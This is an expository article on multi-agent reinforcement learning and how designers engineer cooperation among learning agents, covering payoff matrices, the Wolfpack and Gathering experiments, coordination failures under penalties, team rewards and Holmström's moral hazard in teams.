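# Engineering cooperation among learning agents, and how unbalanced objectives break it

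## Cooperation, defection and learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Some agents share a goal, and some are direct opponents. The hard cases lie in between, where all the agents could do better by working together, but each learns from its own score and can sometimes raise it at the others' expense. Human communities face the same problem when they share a fishery or maintain an irrigation canal, but with software, a designer decides how the agents are scored. Engineering cooperation means choosing the agents' rewards, the rules for their interactions, or the way they train, so that they come to cooperate and keep doing so.

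### Learning from reward

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour through experience to collect more reward, a number it receives after each action. At each step, the agent observes at least part of the state of its environment, acts and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A low γ makes the agent myopic, meaning that it gives little weight to later rewards.

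One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, write its update as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in the direction that most increases expected reward.

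With finitely many states and actions and a suitable α, Q-learning provably finds the best policy, but only for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Several agents learning together are in a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. The game is fully cooperative if all the reward functions are identical, and competitive if the rewards always sum to zero. All other games are mixed-motive, and most of the difficulties arise in them.

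The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the single-agent guarantee no longer holds.

### Greed and fear

Strip a Markov game down to one state, two agents and two actions, and what remains is a payoff matrix. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe such a matrix with four letters. R is the reward each agent gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a social dilemma when these conditions hold:

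- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed and fear are inequalities between payoffs, not feelings. Greed means that an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating when its partner cooperates, and fear means that it earns more by defecting when its partner defects. Three classic games, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, separate the two. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff and then the column agent's.

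| Game | Both cooperate | Row cooperates, column defects | Row defects, column cooperates | Both defect | Greed | Fear | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | no | yes | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | yes | no | one cooperates, the other defects |

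An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It is pure if no agent randomises. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the agents' only difficulty is that neither can be sure the other will cooperate. In each pure equilibrium of Chicken, one agent gives way and the other profits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

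The usual measure of a dilemma's harm is social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards. The price of anarchy is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) classifies any Markov game in which this price exceeds 1 as a social dilemma. For the matrices above, counting only pure equilibria, the price is 6/2 = 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 8/2 = 4 for the Stag Hunt and 6/5 = 1.2 for Chicken. This ranking is a little misleading. The Stag Hunt looks worst but is arguably the easiest to repair, since its best outcome needs no new incentive to sustain it. Chicken looks nearly harmless only because social welfare ignores how rewards are divided, and at equilibrium one agent gets 4 while the other gets 1.

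### Why independent learners drift to defection

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and suppose the partner cooperates with probability x. An agent earns 3x on average by cooperating. By defecting it earns 4x + (1 − x), which is 3x + 1. Defection is ahead by exactly 1, whatever x may be. If the agent itself cooperates with probability y, its expected payoff is

1 + 3x − y.

So each unit of cooperation lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The partner's gain is an externality, a benefit that the agent's action gives someone else and that its own reward leaves out. A learner that adjusts its behavior to increase its own reward will lower y, and its partner will lower x for the same reason. Two agents that start by cooperating with probability 1/2 earn 2 each on average. They end up earning 1 each, even though every step raised the reward of the agent that took it, holding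 the partner's behavior fixed.

Trial and error does not easily undo this. *Learned Collusion* (2023) examines two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that when an agent's partner mostly defects, occasionally trying cooperation only confirms that defecting is best. The agents sometimes escape, but a period of disorganised play can then lower their estimates until they are trapped again.

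When a game is repeated, a partner who remembers the last round can answer cooperation with cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out when this leads a selfish learner to cooperate more. They describe an agent by two probabilities: p, the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly it reciprocates. If cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, an extra unit of cooperation loses the agent c and brings back b times the partner's r. A selfish learner therefore cooperates more when its partner's r is above c/b, and less when it is below. For the matrix above, this threshold is 1/3.

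Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners, all playing one another and updating at once, with c/b set to 1/2. When every agent had the same learning rate, the population first stopped forgiving defections and then converged on unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely, the population ended up at generous tit-for-tat, a policy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, with payoffs close to the social optimum. This happened because the slow learners still had high reciprocity when forgiveness had collapsed throughout the population, which kept enough agents above the threshold at which cooperating increases an agent's payoff.

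There are other exceptions among Q-learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), agents without memory alternate between cooperation and defection in irregular cycles, though cooperation appears only when its gains are large. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents that remember the last round can learn a cooperative policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The proof needs several assumptions, and in the paper's simulations the result disappears if any one of three of them fails. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) finds that two agents can show high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning rate and discount factor. Defection prevails when agents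 ignore past experience or give too little weight to future rewards.

Independent learners do not always defect. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) says they "often" do, which seems about right. This is little comfort to a designer, because whether the agents cooperate can depend on a learning rate that somebody chose for other reasons.

### Cooperation as a whole policy

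Leibo and colleagues object that matrix games treat cooperation and defection as single moves. In realistic settings, they argue, both are courses of behaviour, such as overfishing a lake, that come in degrees and that an agent has to learn to carry out. They replace matrix games with the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which the same payoff inequalities hold between policies instead of single moves.

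To check whether a game qualifies, the experimenter first chooses a measurable behaviour. In Gathering, where two agents collect apples and can briefly knock each other out with a beam, this is how often an agent fires. Policies below a lower threshold count as cooperative, those above an upper threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The experimenter then plays sampled policies against each other and averages their long-run rewards. Two cooperative policies give an estimate of R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives T and S. If the four estimates satisfy the social dilemma inequalities from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues obtained their two sets of policies by training agents under different conditions, such as plentiful or scarce apples. They found that Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack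 both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The estimated matrix compares only the policies used to build it. Mutual cooperation may therefore look stable in the matrix even when an agent could do better by switching to a third policy that nobody trained.

A two-by-two matrix cannot represent larger groups. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses C(k) and D(k), the payoffs to one agent from cooperating and from defecting when k of the others cooperate. In a social dilemma with N agents, universal cooperation must be better for an agent than universal defection, C(N − 1) > D(0), and better than being the only cooperator, C(N − 1) > C(0). Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, and greed means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large. Plotting the two curves against k gives a Schelling diagram, which shows where a lone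 agent would want to switch.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

The two standard test environments both involve apples on a grid, each worth a reward of 1. Commons Harvest is based on a game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and never if there are none. A patch that agents pick clean therefore stays empty until the episode ends.

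A single agent learns to harvest sustainably, but groups do not, at least at first. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, independent learners did fairly well early in training, while they still moved at random. After about 900 episodes, they had become so efficient at finding apples that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as they had under random play. Returns later recovered because the agents learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting, not because they learned restraint. Since total reward rose even as agents spent more time out of play, Perolat and colleagues also track how equally the agents share the rewards, how late in the episode the rewards arrive, and how much of the time agents remain in play.

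In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough, and pollution builds up steadily. In Hughes and colleagues' version, growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river, and each episode starts at that point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the orchard, so each agent does better by picking apples while another cleans.

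In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both environments to run on graphics processors and measured the two motives in each. They found fear in the open version of Commons Harvest, where an agent does better by holding back if all the others do, but a single defector ruins the patches for everybody. They found greed in Clean Up, where an agent does best by staying in the orchard once enough others are cleaning. Independent learners with individual rewards earned a return of 67 in open Commons Harvest and 0 in Clean Up. The same algorithm earned 420 and 970 with one common reward, so the low scores were not due to an inability to do the task.

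### When has a designer engineered cooperation?

High welfare at the end of a training run is weak evidence of cooperation. A stronger claim requires showing that cooperation is an equilibrium, that learners reach it, and that it persists with new partners and under changed conditions.

Learning agents may not reach cooperation even when it is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one two learners will reach. Long repeated games have many more equilibria. By the Folk Theorem, nearly any outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium if the game is long enough. Wolfe and Plotkin stress that equilibrium analysis then cannot predict where a population ends up. Learners can also cooperate when cooperation is not an equilibrium. The memoryless Q-learners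 cycle in and out of cooperation in a game where defection is always the better move.

Cooperation has to be tested with unfamiliar partners because agents that train together can adapt to one another's habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) does this with more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios. The trained agents know the environment but not their partners, and they are sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors in an established group. In one Clean Up scenario, four trained agents must keep the river clean alongside three newcomers who only eat. In another, a trained agent visits a group that already does all the cleaning, so it wastes its time if it helps. An agent that had learned to always clean would do tolerably in the first scenario but badly in the second. A third scenario puts six trained agents with a partner that cleans only when at least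 two others are cleaning.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with uniform learning rates cannot recover its cooperation after a disturbance, but in their simulations a population with varied rates can.

To pass these tests, a designer can change the agents' rewards, the rules for exchange between them, or their training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If each agent's reward also includes part of its partner's, any weight above 1/3 on that part makes cooperation the better choice. Alternatively, the rules can require whoever receives the 3 to transfer between 1 and 3 to the cooperator, which leaves both better off provided the recipient cannot back out. The designer can also leave the payoffs alone and train agents to reciprocate strongly enough, with r above 1/3, that cooperating raises their own net reward.

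## Rewards for joint capture in the Wolfpack experiment

Designers can reward agents more for a joint success than for a solitary one. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried this in the hunting game Wolfpack, in the 2017 study that introduced sequential social dilemmas. Larger rewards for hunting together led to more joint hunting, but the agents' behaviour also depended on how hard it was to learn to cooperate.

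### Two wolves and one prey

In Wolfpack, two learning agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey, around a grid. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. If the other wolf is within a fixed distance of the prey at that moment, called the capture radius, each wolf gets a reward of r_team. Otherwise, the wolf that made the capture gets r_lone and the other gets nothing. Hunting alone carries no penalty. Leibo and colleagues justify setting r_team higher than r_lone with a story in which scavengers can steal a carcass more easily from one wolf than from two.

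The two wolves learn independently, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action from what the wolf currently sees. The standard network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. A wolf sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and chooses among eight actions such as stepping forward, turning or standing still. Episodes last 1,000 steps. During training, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10%. The wolves cannot send messages, so one can coordinate with the other only by watching where it goes.

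Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio r_team/r_lone, trained wolves in each setting, and counted the wolves present at each capture. The average could range from 1, if every capture was solitary, to 2, if every capture was joint. It rose with both the ratio and the radius. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret, because a larger radius makes joint capture easier but also changes what counts as one. Under the larger radius, a wolf that happens to be nearby when its partner touches the prey counts as a cooperator, even if neither wolf has changed its behaviour.

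The wolves found two ways to hunt together. In one, they met first and then moved on the prey as a pair. In the other, one wolf found the prey alone and waited for its partner before making the capture. Both earn the same reward, so a designer does not choose between them by setting r_team.

To estimate the payoff matrix, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from settings with a large radius and a large team bonus, and lone-wolf policies from settings with a small radius and a small bonus. Some settings produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, and others produced games of Chicken or Stag Hunts. The difference matters to a designer because the bonus in a Stag Hunt is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a wolf whose partner also cooperates, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is too small.

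### Gathering and the gains from aggression

The agents in Gathering, the apple-collecting game, are of the same kind. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent that is hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns nothing by itself and is useful only for leaving the shooter alone with the apples.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often they fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples regrew slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. Leibo and colleagues call a long removal a high "conflict cost", but the victim bears it, while the shooter gains a longer period without competition. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed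 the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

Most of the Gathering settings that formed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. They involve greed because an agent can remove its rival and take all the apples. They also involve fear because a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never gets time alone in the orchard, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some.

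Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore look the same when written as payoff matrices. Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment, and this affected the two games differently.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more firing | fewer lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience | less firing | fewer lone captures |
| Higher discount factor | more firing | more lone captures |

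Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to differences in how hard the policies are to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples almost without regard to its rival, but to defect it has to track a moving opponent and aim at it, which takes a larger network. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore the other agent, while a cooperating wolf has to adjust its movements to its partner's. In each game, the extra capacity went into the more complicated policy, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

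*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own summary of the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. The study compared only two network sizes and did not separately measure how long each policy takes to learn. It does seem safe to conclude that more capable agents are not automatically more or less cooperative, even when the payoff matrices are of the same type.

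A deep Q-network learns from a store of its recent steps. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. A larger store contains more experience of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, this helps agents with dodging more than with aiming, and in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

### Is it worth waiting for a partner?

The effect of the discount factor is more puzzling. Suppose a wolf has reached the prey while its partner is still out of range. It can take r_lone now, or wait 20 steps for a partner who comes with probability 0.8. If the partner doesn't come, the prey escapes and the wolf gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.99^20 × r_team, or about 0.65 × r_team, and it pays only if

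r_team / r_lone > 1 / (0.8 × 0.99^20) ≈ 1.53.

A team reward 50% above the lone reward would not be enough. The threshold depends on how often the partner comes, and if that is only 40% of the time, the team reward has to be more than 3.06 times the lone reward. The threshold is lower, at about 1.28 times the lone reward, if the prey stays put and the wolf can still capture it alone if its partner doesn't come.

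The calculation suggests that patience should help cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 3.49, so an impatient wolf needs a much larger bonus before it will wait. Yet Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. They explain that in Gathering, knocking out a rival brings no immediate reward, only easier access to apples later, so a myopic agent has little reason to do it. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to defect, because one agent could not have eaten all the apples. They offer no explanation for Wolfpack.

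Waiting delays later hunts, which raises the threshold for cooperation but does not explain why patient wolves cooperate less. Suppose that a wolf reaches its next prey 20 steps after each hunt ends. A wolf that waits then has fewer hunts in an episode, and the threshold at a discount factor of 0.99 rises from 1.53 to about 2.78. But the threshold still falls as the wolf becomes more patient, towards 2.5 for a wolf that does not discount at all.

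More seriously, the calculation treats the 0.8 chance that the partner will come as fixed. In training, that chance depends on what the partner has learned, which depends in turn on whether this wolf has been waiting. Early on, both wolves move at random and a partner seldom arrives in time, so waiting brings little reward and the wolf learns to attack at once. Its partner then has no reason to come. A patient learner must also estimate rewards over a longer stretch of its partner's changing behaviour, which may make the value of waiting especially hard to learn. This is a guess that the 2017 experiments do not test.

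### When a lone attempt carries a penalty

A wolf that gives up on its partner still receives r_lone. Cooperation is harder to achieve if a lone attempt is penalized. Researchers have mostly studied this case in games where all the agents receive the same reward. The agents still fail to cooperate in these games, even though none can profit at another's expense.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows how this happens in a small matrix game called the climbing game. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward. The last column gives A's average reward for each row while B is still choosing at random.

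| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best outcome is 11, from a0 and b0. But early in training, a0 looks terrible to A, because B chooses something else two times out of three, and one of those combinations gives −30. A's only action with a positive average is a2. B's averages favour b2 for the same reason, so the agents first settle on a2 and b2 and get 5. B then finds by exploring that b1 gives 6 against a2. After B switches, A finds that a1 gives 7 against b1. The agents then stay at a1 and b1, because reaching 11 would require both to switch at the same moment, and an agent that switches alone gets −30.

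Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for every combination. In a simpler coordination game, these agents did only slightly better than independent learners. Such an agent can learn that a0 with b0 gives a reward of 11, but it still chooses each action by its average value, weighted by how often the partner has made each move. If the partner has rarely played b0, a0 has a low average value.

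The size of the penalty matters. In another of their games, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and a mismatched attempt at 10 gives a penalty k, which is zero or negative. If the partner chooses at random among its three actions, each risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3. Any k below −8 therefore makes the safe action look best. In their simulations, the agents became less likely to get the reward of 10 as the penalty grew.

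This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result over everything its partner does, including random exploration, so it rejects an action that would be best with a coordinated partner. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) illustrates this with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They could catch it safely by attacking together, but each hunter's partner initially acts at random, so each learns mainly that attacking leads to injury.

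Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, work out when this happens in a simplified hunt. Two agents stand beside a prey, and each can move left, move right or catch. They receive r if both catch and lose p if only one does. Let q be the probability that the partner tries to catch. If the agent also tries, its expected reward is qr − (1 − q)p. If it moves away, it avoids a lone attempt of its own, but the partner may still make one, so its expected reward is −qp. Catching looks worse than moving when

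r < p (1/q − 2),

leaving out a constant for future rewards. A partner that picks among the three actions at random has q = 1/3, and the agent learns to avoid catching if the penalty is larger than the reward. If the partner tries to catch only one time in ten, the bracket equals 8, and a penalty of 1.25 is enough to cancel a reward of 10. Each agent's caution lowers the q that the other one faces, which makes the other more cautious too. If the partner tries to catch more than half the time, on the other hand, no penalty is large enough to stop the agent from learning.

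### Predators that run from their prey

Larger experiments show the same failure. Many test VDN and QMIX, two popular methods for training a team on a shared reward. VDN (value decomposition networks) estimates the team's future reward as the sum of each agent's score. QMIX combines the scores more flexibly, but raising one agent's score can never lower the total. With both methods, each agent can act alone after training by choosing the action that maximizes its own score.

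In *QTRAN*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) first tested VDN and QMIX on a matrix game with three actions, A, B and C. The agents receive 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Switching from B to A therefore adds 20 if the partner plays A and loses 12 if it doesn't. VDN must give this switch the same value whatever the partner does, and under random play the average is (20 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −1.3. After 20,000 steps of purely random play, VDN valued the joint choice of A at −5.42 and QMIX at −8.08, although its true value is 8. Both methods chose actions that earn 0.

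Son and colleagues then tested the methods on a grid where two or four predators hunt prey. The team earns 1 when at least two predators catch a prey at the same time and loses P when a predator catches one alone. With P at 0.5, all the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and P at 1.0 or 1.5, the agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

Böhmer and colleagues used eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 10 for a joint capture. Without a penalty for lone attempts, VDN did as well as their own method. It became less reliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely at penalties of 1.5 and above. At a penalty of 2, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all finished with a return of 0. Such a small penalty can outweigh a reward of 10 because the effective q is low. A predator on a large grid often has no partner beside the same prey,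 let alone one that tries to catch it at the same moment.

The penalty at which VDN fails varies between tasks. In a similar hunt with a reward of 10, *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VDN succeeded with a penalty of 2 and failed with a penalty of 4. Not all team tasks have this problem. Böhmer and colleagues also tested their method on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where it did about as well as VDN on almost all maps. They conclude that those battles probably do not involve relative overgeneralisation.

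### Getting agents to keep trying

If the trouble comes from averaging over the partner's mistakes, one remedy is to estimate the value of coordinated and uncoordinated attempts separately. Böhmer and colleagues add a term for each linked pair of agents to the sum of individual scores, so the estimate for "we both catch" can be high while the estimate for "I catch alone" stays low. The agents then exchange numerical messages to find the best joint action. When every pair was linked, all training runs solved the hunt at a penalty of 2. When only some pairs were linked, some runs found near-optimal policies and others earned nothing. Böhmer and colleagues suspect that the early successful captures in the failed runs happened to involve agents without a link.

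Relying on messages is a drawback because agents cannot always communicate when they act. Son and colleagues remove the need for messages by learning an unrestricted estimate of the joint value during training, then fitting individual scores whose best actions agree with it. Their method solved the matrix game and most of the hunts, but with four predators and the highest penalty, the basic version never reached a positive reward. A modified version was still improving after ten million steps.

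Claus and Boutilier tried another approach, optimism, in which agents rated each action by the best result it could bring if the partner matched it. In the game with two combinations worth 10, pure optimism did badly because the agents had no way to settle on the same one. When the agents also considered how likely a match was, they reached one of them every time. Later methods, such as hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learning, give bad outcomes less influence on an agent's estimates. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this idea a more formal basis and reports more reliable coordination than the older optimistic methods.

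Agents can also practice on easier tasks, with no change to the estimates. Gupta and colleagues train on many versions of a task at once, with different rewards and penalties. The agents solve the lenient versions first, then use what they learned to explore the harsh one. Partners that learned to catch in an easier task also try it more often in the harder task, which raises q and makes further tasks learnable. *CURO* (2022) uses a curriculum for the same purpose. In its hardest hunt, a capture needs three predators at once and a lone attempt carries a penalty of 2. QMIX with the curriculum solved this task, while the three other methods in the comparison learned nothing useful.

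These successes mostly concern agents that train and act together. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents are brittle with new partners, partly because some free-ride during training. They instead train agents to guard against changes in a partner's behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of optimism. They show that this can reduce free-riding in collaborative games and even lead to better equilibria.

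Both camps may be right, since they address different problems. Optimism helps a learner that would otherwise take its partner's early mistakes too seriously and never discover the joint action. But an agent that has learned to play a0 in the climbing game, confident that its partner will match, gets −30 when paired with a stranger who plays b1. An agent that must find a good joint policy in training and then use it with strangers seems to need some of both approaches, and it is not obvious how to combine them.

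None of this removes the original temptation in Wolfpack to capture the prey alone for a reward of r_lone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever it remains open. In response, it presents a generator of training tasks with a built-in solver that certifies how much cooperation each task requires. Tasks that no agent can complete alone are a good test of whether agents can cooperate, but not of whether the same agents would wait for a partner when r_lone is available.

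### From wolves to traffic

The press in 2017 took the study as a warning about AI systems with clashing goals. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* gave the example of one AI managing a city's traffic flow while another tries to reduce carbon emissions across the state. Driverless cars might similarly each serve their own passengers well but make the roads worse, because nobody had balanced their objectives against everyone else's.

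The Wolfpack experiment did not test whether unbalanced objectives break cooperation, though the worry is reasonable. Both wolves had the same reward function, and when Leibo and colleagues changed the reward for a joint capture relative to a lone one, they changed it equally for both. The apple collectors in Gathering also had identical objectives, and they became aggressive while competing for the same apples. Neither game gave one agent's interests more weight than the other's, and no person had a stake in the outcome. DeepMind's summary mentions traffic only as one of several systems that such models might eventually help people understand and control. To test the warning, an experimenter would need to vary the weight on agents with different objectives, such as a car rewarded for its own travel time and a traffic controller rewarded for total flow.

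## One reward for the whole team

A designer can stop agents from working against one another by giving them all the same reward. This team reward is the sum or average of all the agents' rewards, and every agent receives it regardless of what it did. With the sum as the reward, each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to an agent's reward whatever its partner does. The same change makes cooperation the best move in the Stag Hunt and Chicken.

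Guo and colleagues trained one algorithm with individual rewards and with a common reward in nine environments, and the common reward gave higher returns in all nine. Besides open Commons Harvest and Clean Up, they tested these seven:

| Environment | What the agents face | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the other agent's coins costs it reward | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, closed | One agent can guard a room of apples | 71 | 338 |
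| Commons Harvest, partnership | Guarding a room takes two agents | 69 | 342 |
| Coop Mining | One agent can mine iron, but gold takes several | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Some mushrooms reward only the other agents | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens gain value when an agent gives them away | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | Agents collect tokens that set their moves in the game | 144 | 227 |

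A common reward isn't always the best choice. In Clean Up, agents with a common reward earned a return of 970, while agents that shared only part of their rewards earned 1,780. Guo and colleagues suspect that the agents with a common reward had trouble with credit assignment, working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result.

### Why larger teams learn more slowly

Suppose each agent's contribution to the team reward varies randomly and independently from episode to episode, with a standard deviation of 1. One agent is comparing two actions, and the better one adds 1 more on average. If the agent could see its own contribution, it would need about eight tries of each action before the expected difference was twice its standard error. With a team reward from n agents, the variance is n times as large, so the agent needs about 8n tries of each action, or 80 for a team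 of ten and 800 for a team of a hundred.

Averaging the rewards instead of adding them makes no difference, because it shrinks the noise and the effect of the agent's own action by the same factor.

The calculation assumes that the contributions vary independently. If they rise and fall together, for instance because a poor apple season affects everyone, the number of tries grows roughly with the square of the team's size. The teammates are also learning, so an agent that switches actions while they are improving will see the team reward rise and may credit the switch.

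### Lazy agents

Sunehag, Zambaldi, Jaderberg and colleagues (2017), who introduced VDN, describe how a team reward can mislead agents that learn independently. An agent often gets a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. Sunehag et al. call these rewards spurious because nothing the agent observed or did explains them.

The other problem appeared when a single learner chose the actions of both agents. One agent would learn a useful policy first. The second agent's exploration then hindered the first and lowered the team reward, so the second learned to do very little. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player is the better scorer, a shot by the other usually wastes a chance, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

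The problem is hard to escape because the weaker player's shots do lower the score at that stage. A team with two good scorers might do better than a team with one, but its results would be worse while the second player learned. Sunehag and colleagues expected such problems to get worse with more agents, although their experiments used only two.

Guo and colleagues use the same term for a different problem, free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. An agent that receives the full team reward loses reward by staying idle whenever its help would raise the total, so its laziness is a failure to learn. Staying idle benefits the agent only if it avoids a penalty for acting that its teammates do not share.

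### When a team has to divide real money

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1982) analysed that case for human teams whose members each bear the cost of their own effort and produce a joint output. Everyone can see the output, but not how hard each member worked. Holmström proved that if a rule always divides the whole output among the members, the efficient level of effort is not an equilibrium.

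Suppose three team members split their output equally, and each one who works adds 12 to the output but loses 5 in effort. If all three work, they produce 36, and each gets 12, or 7 after subtracting the effort. A member who shirks while the other two work gets a third of 24, which is 8, and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a member gains only 4 from working and loses 5, so all three shirk and get nothing.

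Changing the shares does not help. When output drops from 36 to 24, nobody knows who shirked, so to deter all three members, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least 5, or 15 altogether. But a rule that pays out all the output can cut total pay by only 12.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves the general theorem by the same argument, assuming that members can vary their effort smoothly and care only about money and the cost of effort. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort adds exactly as much output as it costs. Deterring n members from cutting effort then takes n times the fall in output, so even a team of two fails. A team of two would succeed in the all-or-nothing example, however, because each member would get back 6 for an effort that costs 5.

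The members can avoid the theorem's result if they are willing to throw money away. Suppose each gets 12 if output reaches 36 and nothing if it falls short. A shirker then gives up 12 to save 5. Border gives a similar rule with smaller payments. But all three shirking is also an equilibrium, since a member who works alone loses 5. This makes the game something like a Stag Hunt. And if one member shirks, all three have reason to break the rule and divide the 24 they have produced. Holmström's solution is an outsider who runs the scheme and doesn't have to pay out everything the team produces. He suggests that this gives firms an advantage over partnerships when the firms' owners are partly separate from their workers.

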